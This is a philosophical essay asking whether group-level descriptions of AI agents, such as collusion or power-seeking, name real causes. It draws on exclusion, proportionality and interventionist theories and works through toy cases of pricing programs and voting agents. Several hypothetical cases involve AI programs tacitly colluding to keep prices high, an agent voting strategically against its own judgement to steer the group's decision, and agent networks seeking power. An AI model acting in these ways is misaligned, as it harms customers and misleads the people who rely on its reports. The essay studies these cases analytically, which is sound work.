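# Do group-level descriptions of AI agents, such as collusion, name real causes?

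## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

People who build or study AI systems often describe a group of them as though the group itself had acted. They say that pricing algorithms collude, that a swarm of agents attacked a website, or that a network of AI systems seeks power. The question is whether such a description names a cause of what happened or only abbreviates a longer account of what each system did. Philosophers of social science have long argued about the same question for crowds, firms and nations. Investigators can pose it more exactly for software, because they can often copy the members of a group and run them separately, then together again.

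Suppose two sellers stock the same kettle. Each pays 20 for it and lets a program set the selling price. Both programs have held the price at 30 for months, though two shops competing hard would end up near 22. An investigator obtains a full description of each program: its code, its stored data, and the feed through which it receives the rival's price. She can calculate every price that either program will set. If someone then tells her that the programs are colluding, does she learn anything?

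The answer depends partly on what "collusion" means. It can mean prices above the competitive level, strategies that reward high prices and punish price cuts, or an agreement. In the first sense, "prices are high because the programs collude" is circular. In the second, "collude" refers to how each program responds to the other, which somebody could change without changing today's price. In the third, it refers to what the parties communicated and accepted, and the code might contain no trace of that.

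### Groups and their components

A component is one agent or program in a group, with its own dispositions to act. A collective description describes the group as a whole, such as "they collude" or "the swarm attacked". Groups often have properties that their components lack. Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of such properties. So the mere fact that one program cannot collude by itself proves nothing interesting.

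Most parties to the debate accept supervenience, the claim that a group cannot differ without some difference in its agents, their states or their relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives a general slogan for any two sets of properties: "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". If the kettle sellers' programs stop colluding, something must have changed in a program, in its data, or in the feed between them. Cutting the feed may lead the pair to set quite different prices, even though the code of both programs stays the same.

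Supervenience does not require the reverse. The components can differ while the collective description stays true, and many different pairs of programs could hold a kettle at 30. Each particular set of individual behaviours that makes the collective description true is called a realiser. Supervenience also explains nothing by itself, because it is only the claim that two sets of facts vary together, without a reason why they do. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, makes a related distinction about human society. It is a truism that society consists of people, who follow its rules and fill its roles. The claim that facts about individuals alone must explain every social fact is a further doctrine that needs its own argument.

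Many collective descriptions depend on a macro-variable, a quantity computed from many agents, such as their average price or the share of them that hold an opinion. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, notes that interesting large-scale states typically average over the states of the parts and so compress the information about them. For example, two prices of 30 have the same average as prices of 25 and 35.

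### What it takes to be a cause

On the interventionist account, X causes Y if an intervention on X, which means setting X from outside, would change Y under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because atmospheric pressure causes both. Changing the reading by hand would not bring on a storm. Similarly, the kettle prices set by two sellers' programs could rise together because a wholesaler charged both sellers more. To find out whether one program's price affects the other's, an experimenter has to override the first price and watch the second. Statisticians write this operation as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x.

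Not all meddling counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

- The intervention alone must determine X, so that the usual causes of X lose their hold on it.
- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It must not itself result from something that influences Y by such a route.
- It must leave the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from X to Y.

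An experimenter who cuts one kettle price by announcing a sale on a public website breaks the second condition, because the rival program may react to the announcement.

The effect of X also depends on background circumstances. For example, a rival may respond to a price cut when its shelves are full but not when it has sold out. A null result also doesn't always mean that X has no effect on Y. If X raises Y along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another, changing X alone will not change Y. The direct effect appears only when the experimenter holds the intermediate variable fixed.

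Critics object that the account is circular because its definition of an intervention already uses causal terms. Its defenders concede that it does not reduce causation to anything else. They reply that one can know that X was set properly without yet knowing whether X affects Y, and that experimenters rely on this whenever they learn something new. Woodward (2015), in *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, presents the account as a contribution to method, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is. So showing that a group-level variable is a cause in this sense does not reveal a new kind of force.

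A harder problem is that people can manipulate some causes in several ways, with different results. Some statisticians and epidemiologists hold that causal claims about such variables have no clear meaning. Macro-variables are open to this objection. For example, people can set an average price only by setting particular prices, and many combinations of prices give the same average.

### Three claims about a group

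Someone who says that a group did something may be making any of three claims. The interaction claim is that the group does things that nobody could predict by testing its agents one at a time. The difference-maker claim is that changing the group-level property changes the outcome, whichever individual behaviours make up that property. The extra-power claim is that the group-level property has effects that nobody could work out, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the agents, their states, their relations and the rules by which they act.

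An example with five identical agents is enough to distinguish the claims. Each agent holds option A or option B. In every round, each agent looks at all the agents present, including itself, and adopts the option that more of them hold. (Language-model agents conform less strictly, at rates that researchers have measured.) If three agents start with A and two with B, all five hold A after one round, but if two of the same five start with A and three with B, they all end with B.

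An agent tested alone sees only its own option, so that option is the majority and the agent keeps it. From five such tests, we would predict that a 3–2 split never changes. It does change when the agents are in a group, so the interaction claim holds. The extra-power claim fails because we can calculate the group's behavior from the copying rule, the starting options and the fact that everyone sees everyone, and each agent only follows its own rule.

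This example supports the difference-maker claim. The macro-variable is the number of agents that hold A. All ten arrangements in which three of the five agents hold A lead to unanimity on A, and all ten in which two hold A lead to B. An experimenter who moves the count from three to two therefore flips the outcome, whichever agents she changes. With four agents at A and one at B, switching any single agent leaves the result at A, so no one agent makes the difference, but a change of majority still does. However, that change of majority is itself a change in at least two agents. Philosophers who press the exclusion argument conclude that the individual agents leave nothing for the majority to cause, and counting cases does not answer their argument.

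The difference-maker claim fails under a slightly different rule, in which the agents ignore the count and copy the first agent whenever it is present. Of the ten arrangements with three agents at A, six have the first agent at A and end in A, and the other four end in B. Setting the count to three therefore has no single result, which is the ambiguity the statisticians objected to. The interaction claim still holds, because agents two to five would each have kept their option if left alone.

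The strength of the interaction claim depends on how the agents are tested. An experimenter could show one agent four dummy companions, vary the options they display, and discover the majority rule in a few trials. She could then predict what five real agents would do. The philosopher C. D. Broad set a much higher bar in 1925, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* recounts. He required that nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts "in isolation or in other wholes". The five agents fall far short of that bar, since tests on one agent are enough to predict what the group will do. When a group surprises people who have tested its members separately, the separate tests may have been poor.

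Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put something close to the interaction claim into a formula. Let F be a requirement that a system either meets or fails, let πᵢ be the policy of agent i (its rule for choosing actions), and let π be the joint policy of all N agents. The system has an emergent property when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N),

that is, when the verdict on the group differs from the verdict obtained by checking the agents one by one and requiring that all of them pass. The majority-copying agents qualify if F is "every agent keeps its starting option": each passes alone, and the group fails.

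The researchers use two grid worlds as examples. In one, two agents must get through the same bottleneck to reach targets on opposite sides. Some agents planned their routes and others learned by trial and error, with a penalty of 1 for each step and a reward of 50 for each target. The researchers prepared the agents separately and then ran them together. Both kinds of agent showed drops in performance and failures that could threaten safety. The researchers attribute these problems to the designer having to split one requirement for the whole system into separate requirements for each agent, which loses something in the process.

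The researchers also conclude that an emergent property cannot be derived solely from the individual policies. This is true if the policies are taken without the map and the fact that the agents meet on it. Anyone with the map and both policies can simulate the encounter, as the researchers did. Their result is good evidence for the interaction claim but has no bearing on extra powers.

### Weak and strong emergence

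"Emergence" covers several of these ideas, so it helps to define two meanings. A property of a group is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts but can be derived only by working through their interactions. Under Bedau's stricter definition, one can derive the large-scale state from the rule that governs the parts and from external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation.

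Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid on which each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives when two or three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off debris. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run it. He argues that even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps, only faster, so the need for simulation does not come from human limits. The five copying agents do not meet his definition, because a head count gives the answer at once. A group can therefore satisfy the interaction claim without being even weakly emergent.

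Other writers define weak emergence differently. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and in an older note he describes emergence as a psychological property. On that view, whether a swarm's conduct is emergent depends partly on the observer. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, keeps Bedau's condition and adds that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that some description of them is shorter than the full record. Her addition seems sensible for AI agents, because a hundred of them could produce a log that nobody can reproduce without rerunning the system, and that log might still contain no pattern worth describing at the group level.

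A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the parts, even in principle. Bedau criticizes Timothy O'Connor's version, in which a property of the whole supervenes on the parts and still influences them directly, beyond what the parts do to one another. This is the general form of the extra-power claim, and it shows why supervenience alone does not refute that claim. Bedau finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He accepts only a weaker downward causation, in which the whole affects a part through the activity of the other parts, as when the three agents at A bring over the two at B. For the kettle sellers, O'Connor's kind of strong emergence would require a program to set a price that its code, data and inputs do not yield.

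Chalmers believes in strong emergence but finds only one clear case of it, consciousness. He thinks a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could deduce everything else, including economics, from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes accept strong emergence more widely in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*. They argue from the proven result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. This limit would do little to support the extra-power claim, because each step of a run follows from the rules even when nobody can deduce how the run ends.

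### Naming a cause and explaining well

Whether a collective description names a cause depends on what would happen under interventions, while whether it explains well depends on what somebody understands after hearing it. People often confuse the two. A complete printout of both pricing programs and their data would list causes of the kettle's price, but it would help few readers see why quite different programs might also have arrived at 30. Bedau makes the general point that simulations can be too detailed for anyone to survey and can hide a simpler explanation that covers many systems. A description can also be clear without naming a cause. "The agents reached a consensus" clearly summarizes how the five agents ended up, but the consensus did not cause the switches that produced it.

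The traditional dispute in the social sciences is mostly about explanation. Methodological individualism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces to Max Weber, requires an explanation of a social phenomenon to show how the phenomenon results from individual actions and the mental states that motivate them. Methodological holism, as the encyclopedia's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes it, holds that some purely social explanations, such as "the war broke out because of the depression", are acceptable without such an account. Neither doctrine settles what an intervention would change. A holist can accept "three of the five held A" as an explanation without believing in any power beyond the five copying rules.

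## Whether a group-level property has causal work left to do

When a change of majority flips the outcome among five copying agents, at least one agent has also changed, and the changes in individual agents seem to account for everything that follows, leaving nothing for the majority to cause. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. They have mostly argued about it for minds and brains, where the worry is that an intention cannot move an arm if the neurons already do. With few changes, the argument and most of the replies to it also apply to groups.

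### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed the argument in several works, among them *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). His target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones, are distinct from them, and still cause things. To apply the argument to a group, let G be a property of the group, let P be the realiser that makes the group G on some occasion, and let E be the outcome. The premises then become:

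1. Supervenience: G cannot change unless something changes in the agents, their states or their relations.
2. Distinctness: G is a different property from P, because other realisers could also have made the group G.
3. Completeness: P is sufficient for E.
4. Exclusion: no effect has two distinct sufficient causes, except in cases of overdetermination, such as two marksmen who each fire a fatal shot at the same moment.
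5. No overdetermination: G and P are not like the two marksmen.

An effect cannot have two distinct sufficient causes unless it is overdetermined. If a group-level property G caused an effect E, E would have two such causes without being overdetermined, so G does not cause E. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes this argument as the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism.

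It is hard to escape the argument by denying its last premise. List and Menzies point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that when more than one marksman shoots a victim, we can ask whether the victim would have died if only one had fired. But we cannot ask what would have happened if the agents had behaved exactly as they did, and stood in the same relations, without the group property that their behaviour made up.

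The same problem arises even if group properties cause only other group properties. Suppose a price war this month leads to a high average price next month. An average can rise only if particular prices rise, so the price war would have to act on those prices. But each of them already has a sufficient cause in some program and its inputs.

As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) recounts, Kim held that there are mental causes and therefore rejected nonreductive physicalism, giving up Distinctness. If we treat groups the same way, "the pair punishes price cuts" refers, on each occasion, to two particular rules and the feed that connects them, and the punishing causes exactly what they cause.

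Kim also allowed that many properties of wholes can be causes. A table with a mass of ten kilograms can do things that none of its particles can do, and Kim counted its mass as a real cause. Similarly, he could accept "two programs with these rules, joined by this feed" as the cause of a price. His argument threatens the more abstract property that many different arrangements share. Kim's position is therefore compatible with the interaction claim and rules out the extra-power claim. It also rules out the difference-maker claim if that claim is about a cause distinct from the realiser, although Kim could grant that the outcome would have been different without G.

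The exclusion argument is less damaging to groups than it first appears, for two reasons. First, Completeness holds only if P includes the relations between the agents. What each agent does when tested alone is not sufficient for the outcome, as the copying agents showed. Second, an individual agent is also a whole made of parts. A program's pricing rule supervenes on the states of a processor, and many different sequences of those states could realise the same rule. If exclusion shows that the group does nothing, the same steps seem to show that the pricing rule does nothing either, and so on down to the lowest level of physics. Ned Block and other critics raised this objection about levels in general. Kim answered that his argument concerns two properties of the same object, not the properties of wholes and parts. But that answer protects many properties of groups too. So someone who says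 "the swarm did nothing, the agents did it" needs a reason other than the exclusion argument to stop at the agents.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo replied in *Mental Causation* (1992) with the example of a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so the Exclusion premise implies that its being red did not cause the peck. That seems wrong, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

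Yablo concluded that red and scarlet do not compete as causes, since being scarlet is one way of being red. He also concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect: it should include what the effect required and leave out what it did not. List and Menzies summarise his test roughly as follows: redness is proportional to the peck if a red target of another shade would still have drawn a peck, and no broader property, such as being coloured, would have been enough without redness.

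*Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes a weaker form of Yablo's conclusion, that "the red caused the peck" is preferable to "the scarlet caused the peck", from a stronger form, that in this case the first statement is true and the second is false. Much of the later dispute depends on which form someone is defending. The weaker form could be just advice about explaining well, and Kim could accept it without changing his mind about causes.

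Among the majority-copying agents, "three agents held A" is proportional to unanimity on A, while "agents one, two and four held A" is too specific and "some agents held A" is too broad. Yablo's view therefore supports the difference-maker claim for the majority. It does not support the extra-power claim, because a target's redness has no influence on Sophie the pigeon beyond what its particular shade and her training already determine.

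### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit conceded more to Kim. In *Program Explanation* (1990) they distinguished an efficacious property, which produces the effect, from one that is only causally relevant. A causally relevant property "programs" for the effect, meaning that its presence ensures that some efficacious property or other will be there to produce the effect, much as a computer program ensures a result that the machinery produces.

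A standard illustration is a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would do this, though the temperature itself struck nothing. Someone who knows only about the molecule might think the flask would have survived if that molecule had been elsewhere.

Suppose a thousand agents overload a website, and one agent's request arrives just as the server runs out of memory. Blocking that agent would have changed little, because another agent's request would have arrived a moment later. The volume of traffic "programs for" the crash, meaning it ensures that some individual requests will produce it.

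On this account, the interaction claim can be true, but the extra-power claim is false. The difference-maker claim is true as a claim about relevance, but the group property produces nothing. The same regress appears here, because the last request is itself made up of electrical events that did the physical work. By the same standard, the request may only have programmed for the crash. If only the bottom level produces effects, an agent's decision is merely relevant too, just as the group property is.

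### List and Menzies's two conditions

List and Menzies question the idea of causation on which the Exclusion premise depends. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference. G makes a difference to E when two conditions hold:

- if G were present, E would be present;
- if G were absent, E would be absent.

List and Menzies assess both conditions over the situations most similar to the actual one. In David Lewis's theory of such conditionals, the first condition holds automatically whenever G and E are both present, because no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself. List and Menzies relax this rule and count some other situations as equally relevant. E must accompany G in those situations too, so the first condition no longer holds automatically.

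They illustrate the test with a drug that cures patients at 150 mg or more but not at any lower dose. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured the patient. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have cured the patient. "A dose of at least 150 mg" passes both.

List and Menzies take a more realistic example from Woodward, involving a quantity computed from many components. Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes where the animal intends to reach. From the neurons' firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing can give the same rate, so List and Menzies treat the intention as the difference-maker and the exact sequence as too specific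 to be one. The recordings show only that the rates predict the movement, and it would take an intervention to show that they cause it.

Kim anticipated this kind of reply and said that he meant causation as production, a stronger relation than one event's depending on another. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly. If it only means that the effect reliably follows the cause, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would count as producing his not becoming pregnant. Their complaint is less convincing for software, because an investigator can often trace which program read a message, what it computed and which price it then wrote, and that seems a fair example of production. The components do all the reading and writing, but a regulator who wants to know what to change to bring prices down is asking about difference-making.

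List and Menzies prove that a group property and its realiser can both make a difference to an effect, but only when the effect would vanish if the group property had a slightly different realiser. They call such a causal relation realisation-sensitive. When the effect would survive a different realiser, the higher-level property makes the difference and the realiser does not. They call this downwards exclusion, and it is the reverse of Kim's conclusion. In upwards exclusion, only the realiser makes the difference. For example, if a pigeon pecks only at crimson, the target's being crimson makes the difference, not its being red. Which of these holds depends on the system, so analysing the word "cause" cannot settle it.

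### Two ways to punish a price cut

The kettle sellers illustrate these possibilities. Each seller pays 20 per kettle. Suppose 100 customers a week will buy at any price up to 30. They all go to the cheaper seller and split evenly when the prices are equal, so when both sellers charge 30, each makes a profit of 500 a week. Now and then one program cuts its price by 1 for a fixed trial period. It keeps the cut only if it made more money than it would have otherwise. The other program can respond after one week. It may ignore the cut, match it, or drop to 22 until the trial ends. Both programs follow the same rule, and after a failed trial both return to their old price.

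The pair punishes cuts jointly if each program responds to the other's price cut with a cut of its own. If only one program did so, that program could cut its own price without being punished. Joint punishment can be realised in two ways here, with both programs matching a cut or both dropping to 22. The table shows what a program makes if it cuts its price from 30 to 29. Without the cut, it would make 5,000 in ten weeks or 1,000 in two.

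| Rule of both programs | Made in a ten-week trial | Final price | Made in a two-week trial | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cut | 9,000 | 22 | 1,800 | 22 |
| Match the cut | 4,950 | 30 | 1,350 | 23 |
| Drop to 22 | 900 | 30 | 900 | 30 |

The first case is the ten-week trial with two programs that match price cuts. A program that cuts its price makes 900 in the first week, when it has all the customers, and 450 in each of the other nine, for a total of 4,950. The cut doesn't pay, so the price returns to 30. If the pair punished cuts, whether by matching them or by dropping to 22, the price would stay at 30. If it did not punish them, the price would slide to 22. Joint punishment therefore passes both of List and Menzies's conditions. Matching passes only the first, because programs that did not match might have dropped to 22 instead, and the price would still have stayed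 at 30. This is downwards exclusion, and the difference-maker claim holds for the pair.

Suppose the trial lasts two weeks and both programs drop to 22. A cutter makes 900 in the first week and nothing in the second, so it gives up the cut. If the programs had matched the cut instead, the cutter would have made 1,350 and kept the cut, and further cuts would have brought the price down to 23. Dropping to 22 now makes the difference, rather than joint punishment, which includes matching and so could have occurred without keeping the price at 30. An investigator who reported that the price stayed high "because the programs punish cuts" would have named too broad a property.

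That verdict assumes matching was a realistic alternative. Suppose the vendor has never offered it and no training run has produced it. Then every joint punishment worth considering is a drop to 22, and both joint punishment and the drop pass the two conditions. The difference-maker claim now depends on a very short list of behaviours.

So the verdict depends on which alternatives count as similar to the actual situation. List and Menzies accept this, and follow Woodward in holding that context and the habits of a discipline help decide which ones count. Economists, for example, sometimes require a basic causal relation to survive changes in what people know and in relative costs. An investigator studying software can be more definite, as long as she says which alternatives she used. She can list the settings a vendor sells, or train the programs many times and record the rules they end up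 with.

The case does not support the claim that a group-level property has extra causal power, because every figure in the table follows from the two programs' rules, the customers' behaviour and the length of the trial.

### Whether anyone can intervene on a group property

Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that Woodward's own theory excludes higher-level causes, and does so from weaker premises than Kim's. In Woodward's theory, an intervention on a variable must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable. To switch off joint punishment, an experimenter has to change the programs' rules, which also affect the price. The rules are not an intermediate step between joint punishment and the price, because joint punishment does not cause the rules that make it up. The change in the rules is therefore a confounder. The experimenter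 cannot remove it, because supervenience prevents her from changing joint punishment while keeping all the rules fixed. No permissible intervention on joint punishment exists, so it causes nothing under this definition.

Woodward replies that it is a mistake to control for the realiser when testing the property that it realises. An experimenter should hold fixed an ordinary confounder, such as a wholesaler raising the cost of both sellers' kettles, because it can vary independently of the programs' rules. A property and its realiser cannot vary independently in that way, so an experimenter cannot change the property while holding its realiser fixed. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward argues that interventionism allows a property to be a cause even though it supervenes on a different property.

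Baumgartner contends that Woodward's earlier loosening of the theory either does not apply to these cases or makes the causal claims meaningless. His later paper, *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, discusses revised versions of the theory that allow higher-level causes. Even if we accept one of these versions, the experimenter's results also fit a model in which only the rules are causes, because she never sees joint punishment change while the rules stay the same.

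Critics add that the relaxed standard is too permissive, because it can credit a whole with something that one part did. With the agents that copy the first agent, for example, if an experimenter lowers the count from three to two by switching the first agent, the outcome flips, so the count appears to be responsible. But if she changes the count by switching the fourth agent, the outcome stays the same. She can address this problem by varying the realiser while keeping the group property fixed, although she cannot change the group property while keeping its realiser fixed. If the outcome stays the same across many realisers and changes when the group property does, that is good evidence that the property is a difference-maker. It is not evidence of a cause over and above the agents, but the difference-maker claim does not require one.

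Alexander Gebharter revived the exclusion argument using causal Bayesian networks, diagrams that encode which variables help to predict which others. Once someone knows both programs' rules, learning that the pair punishes price cuts does not improve her prediction of the price, so an arrow from joint punishment to the price looks redundant. In *Antireductionist Interventionism*, Stern and Eva (2020) defend the interventionists and object to Gebharter's assumptions about how such networks relate to causal relevance. Their position seems stronger, because the rules determine joint punishment by definition. Learning about joint punishment would therefore add no information whether or not it made a difference to the price.

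### Whether proportionality depends on the choice of variables

Laura Franklin-Hall raised a different difficulty in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"* (2016). Suppose the variable describing Sophie's target has only two values, scarlet and cyan. She pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value corresponds to one result and "scarlet" looks perfectly proportional. The same problem arises in the kettle case. If the only options are matching and ignoring, then matching makes all the difference in a ten-week trial. The group property came out as the better cause only because the options also included dropping to 22.

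One answer is to require that the variable cover every relevant alternative. This rules out the two-valued variables, but a variable with all three rules as its values would still predict every result in the table, and so would an even more detailed one. In his later work, Woodward accepts that proportionality permits broad variables but does not require them. He adds that the most detailed physical explanation is never available in practice, because nobody knows the exact physical state. But an investigator studying AI agents may have all the code and every message, so this practical defence of higher-level description is weaker for software than for people. She may still prefer the group description because it is short, but she could in principle do without it.

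Another answer is to state which alternative the cause is being compared with. Matching the cut rather than ignoring it kept the price at 30. Matching it rather than dropping to 22 made no difference, because either response would have kept the price at 30. Both claims are true and compatible. List and Menzies already treat causal claims as contrastive, and stating the contrast removes much of the apparent rivalry between the group and its components. The drawback is that "downwards exclusion" then sounds less dramatic, because the particular rules still make a difference relative to some alternatives.

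In *Against Proportionality* (2012), Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object to the proportionality requirement itself. If several values of a variable give the same effect, none of them is proportional to it, even though a person can produce the effect by choosing one of them. In the drug example, a doctor gives 150 mg and the patient recovers, yet on List and Menzies's test the dose of exactly 150 mg did not cause the recovery. Shapiro and Sober had earlier used Woodward's theory to defend higher-level causes, so they can accept the difference-maker claim without proportionality.

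*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* likewise concludes that nobody should rely on proportionality to defend higher-level causes against Kim. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds two problems in their account but proposes a version of proportionality closer to Yablo's that still counts some higher-level properties as causes. The safest position is probably the weaker form of Yablo's conclusion. On this view, the particular rules can also be causes of a high price, but joint punishment is the better cause to cite, because an investigator can infer from it that replacing one form of punishment with another would not help customers.

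### Causes that seem to act from the top down

People also say that a group acts on its own members, for instance that the majority converted the last dissenter. In *Top-Down Causation Without Top-Down Causes* (2007), Carl Craver and William Bechtel argue that a whole does not cause the behaviour of the parts that make it up at that moment, because the whole and its parts are not separate enough for one to cause the other. The parts and their organisation constitute the whole. Craver and Bechtel treat an apparent top-down cause as a combination of constitution and ordinary causation.

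If four agents hold A and a fifth holds B, the four agents' choices constitute the majority. The fifth agent reads those choices, applies its copying rule and switches to A, which is ordinary causation. The majority has no additional causal role. Craver and Bechtel can thus accept the interaction claim, but they reject the idea that a whole acts on its own parts, which is a version of the extra-power claim.

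Craver and Bechtel's analysis threatens the difference-maker claim less. The majority in one round comes before the switch in the next, so the switch is not part of the majority that is supposed to explain it. The fifth agent would have switched no matter which three or four of the others had held A. One can accept Craver and Bechtel's account of how the influence reached the fifth agent and still agree with List and Menzies that the majority made the difference.

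### When an explanation has to refer to the group

In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) accept the individualist view that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. They also accept the holist view that a description of individuals can miss properties that matter for explaining what happened. These views conflict only if one assumes that whatever fixes the facts must also be the best explanation of them.

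List and Spiekermann think that an explanation must refer to the group when three conditions hold. The system must allow descriptions at more than one level. Its higher-level properties must be multiply realisable, meaning that different individual behaviours could make up the same group property. And the causal relation must be robust, meaning that the effect depends on the group property being present and not on how individuals realise it. If the effect does depend on how individuals realise the property, an explanation in terms of individuals is adequate. They illustrate the boundary with ethnic conflicts, social networks and relations between states.

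On their view, the difference-maker claim is true wherever the robustness condition holds. The view is compatible with the interaction claim, and it does not require the extra-power claim because it keeps supervenience and adds no new forces. It does not settle whether a group can be an agent with goals of its own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses "methodological holism" for the thesis that group-level explanations are indispensable, which is separate from the thesis that some of them need no account of the individuals. List and Spiekermann's argument supports the first thesis for some systems. It gives the second much less support, because finding out whether the effect is robust requires examining the individual behaviours. An investigator who has seen two kettle programs hold a price at 30 cannot tell from the price alone whether she needs a group-level explanation. She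 has to know what other rules the programs might have had and what would have happened under each. In the worked case, she would also need to know how long the trial lasted.

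## Whether a group of agents can have goals of its own, such as power

The claim that a network of AI systems seeks power goes further than the claim that two kettle programs punish price cuts, which describes how the programs respond to each other. Seeking power implies a goal, perhaps one that no system in the network has. Christian List and Philip Pettit have made the best-known case that a group can hold views and pursue aims of its own. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting.

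### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to install a software update. They should install it only if it is safe (p) and needed (q). Each agent votes on p, on q, and on whether both are true.

| | Safe (p)? | Needed (q)? | Safe and needed (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

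A majority of a group of agents can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q", even if each agent is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit discusses a legal case with the opposite pattern. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

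The agents can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on whether to install the update, and they decide not to. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote only on p and q and infer the decision from the results, so they install the update even though two of the three think they should not. If there is also a third condition, that the update is affordable, and each agent rejects a different condition, then every condition passes by two votes to one and the group installs an update that all its members reject.

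List and Pettit proved that many voting procedures share this problem with majority voting. Some combination of votes will produce an inconsistent or incomplete set of group views under any procedure that accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone. To ensure consistency, a group must give up completeness or one of these conditions, for example by letting its view on a proposition differ from what its members think about it. List and Pettit conclude that such a group forms attitudes of its own. Two groups with matching sets of individual views can even reach different group views because they use different procedures.

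The dilemma supports the interaction claim, at least when the investigator does limited testing. If she asks each agent separately whether to install the update, she hears one Yes and two Noes and predicts the group's decision wrongly. If she asks each agent whether the update is safe and whether it is needed, and knows the procedure, she predicts correctly. The dilemma does not support the extra-power claim, because the group's decision follows from the agents' six votes on safety and need and the rule for combining them. List and Pettit accept supervenience. They deny only that the group's view on a proposition depends on the members' views on that same proposition.

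### Whether the group's view is only bookkeeping

A critic can accept all this and still say that the group's "view" is just a tally of votes. The agents voted, a script counted the votes, and the update was applied. For the critic, calling the result a belief or decision of the group adds nothing to this description.

One version of the objection concerns strategic voting. Agent 2 considers the update safe but unneeded. If it expects the premise-based procedure to lead to installation, it can vote No on safety too. The majority then votes No on safety, and the group does not install the update. An observer who treats the group as a single agent would report that it had changed its mind about safety, though no member had. To understand the result, she has to look at what agent 2 wanted and what it knew about the procedure. This objection is serious for groups whose members care about the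 outcome, but weaker for programs that report each judgement regardless of the outcome.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* empirically tests the claim that the dilemma commits social scientists to the existence of group minds. The study found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It did find hints of a gap between the rationality people expect of an individual and what they expect of majority voting. The paper argues that the theory of how groups combine judgements helps people design institutions but doesn't show what kinds of minds exist. The update case fits this view well, because switching the procedure reverses the decision without changing any agent's opinion, and a designer needs to know that whether or not the group has a mind.

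But bookkeeping can also be a cause. Three agents voting on two conditions can produce 64 patterns of votes. Under the premise-based procedure, 16 of them give the verdict "install", and the update is installed in all 16 of those cases and in none of the others. The verdict therefore meets List and Menzies's two conditions for difference-making. Each of the four Yes votes on p and q in the table was also decisive, so the members made a difference too. One script stores the verdict, and another reads it and installs the update. If nothing in the system had read the verdict and an analyst had worked it out afterwards from the votes, it would only have been a summary. So an investigator who hears that a group of agents "believed" or "decided" something can ask whether any part of the system stored that belief or decision and acted on it.

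The discursive dilemma shows only that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Even if the group stores its verdict, that is not nearly enough to give it a goal. On List and Pettit's account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A group with a goal should keep working towards it when circumstances change, for instance by finding another route when someone blocks the first. Researchers have proposed ways to test for this from behaviour using causal models.

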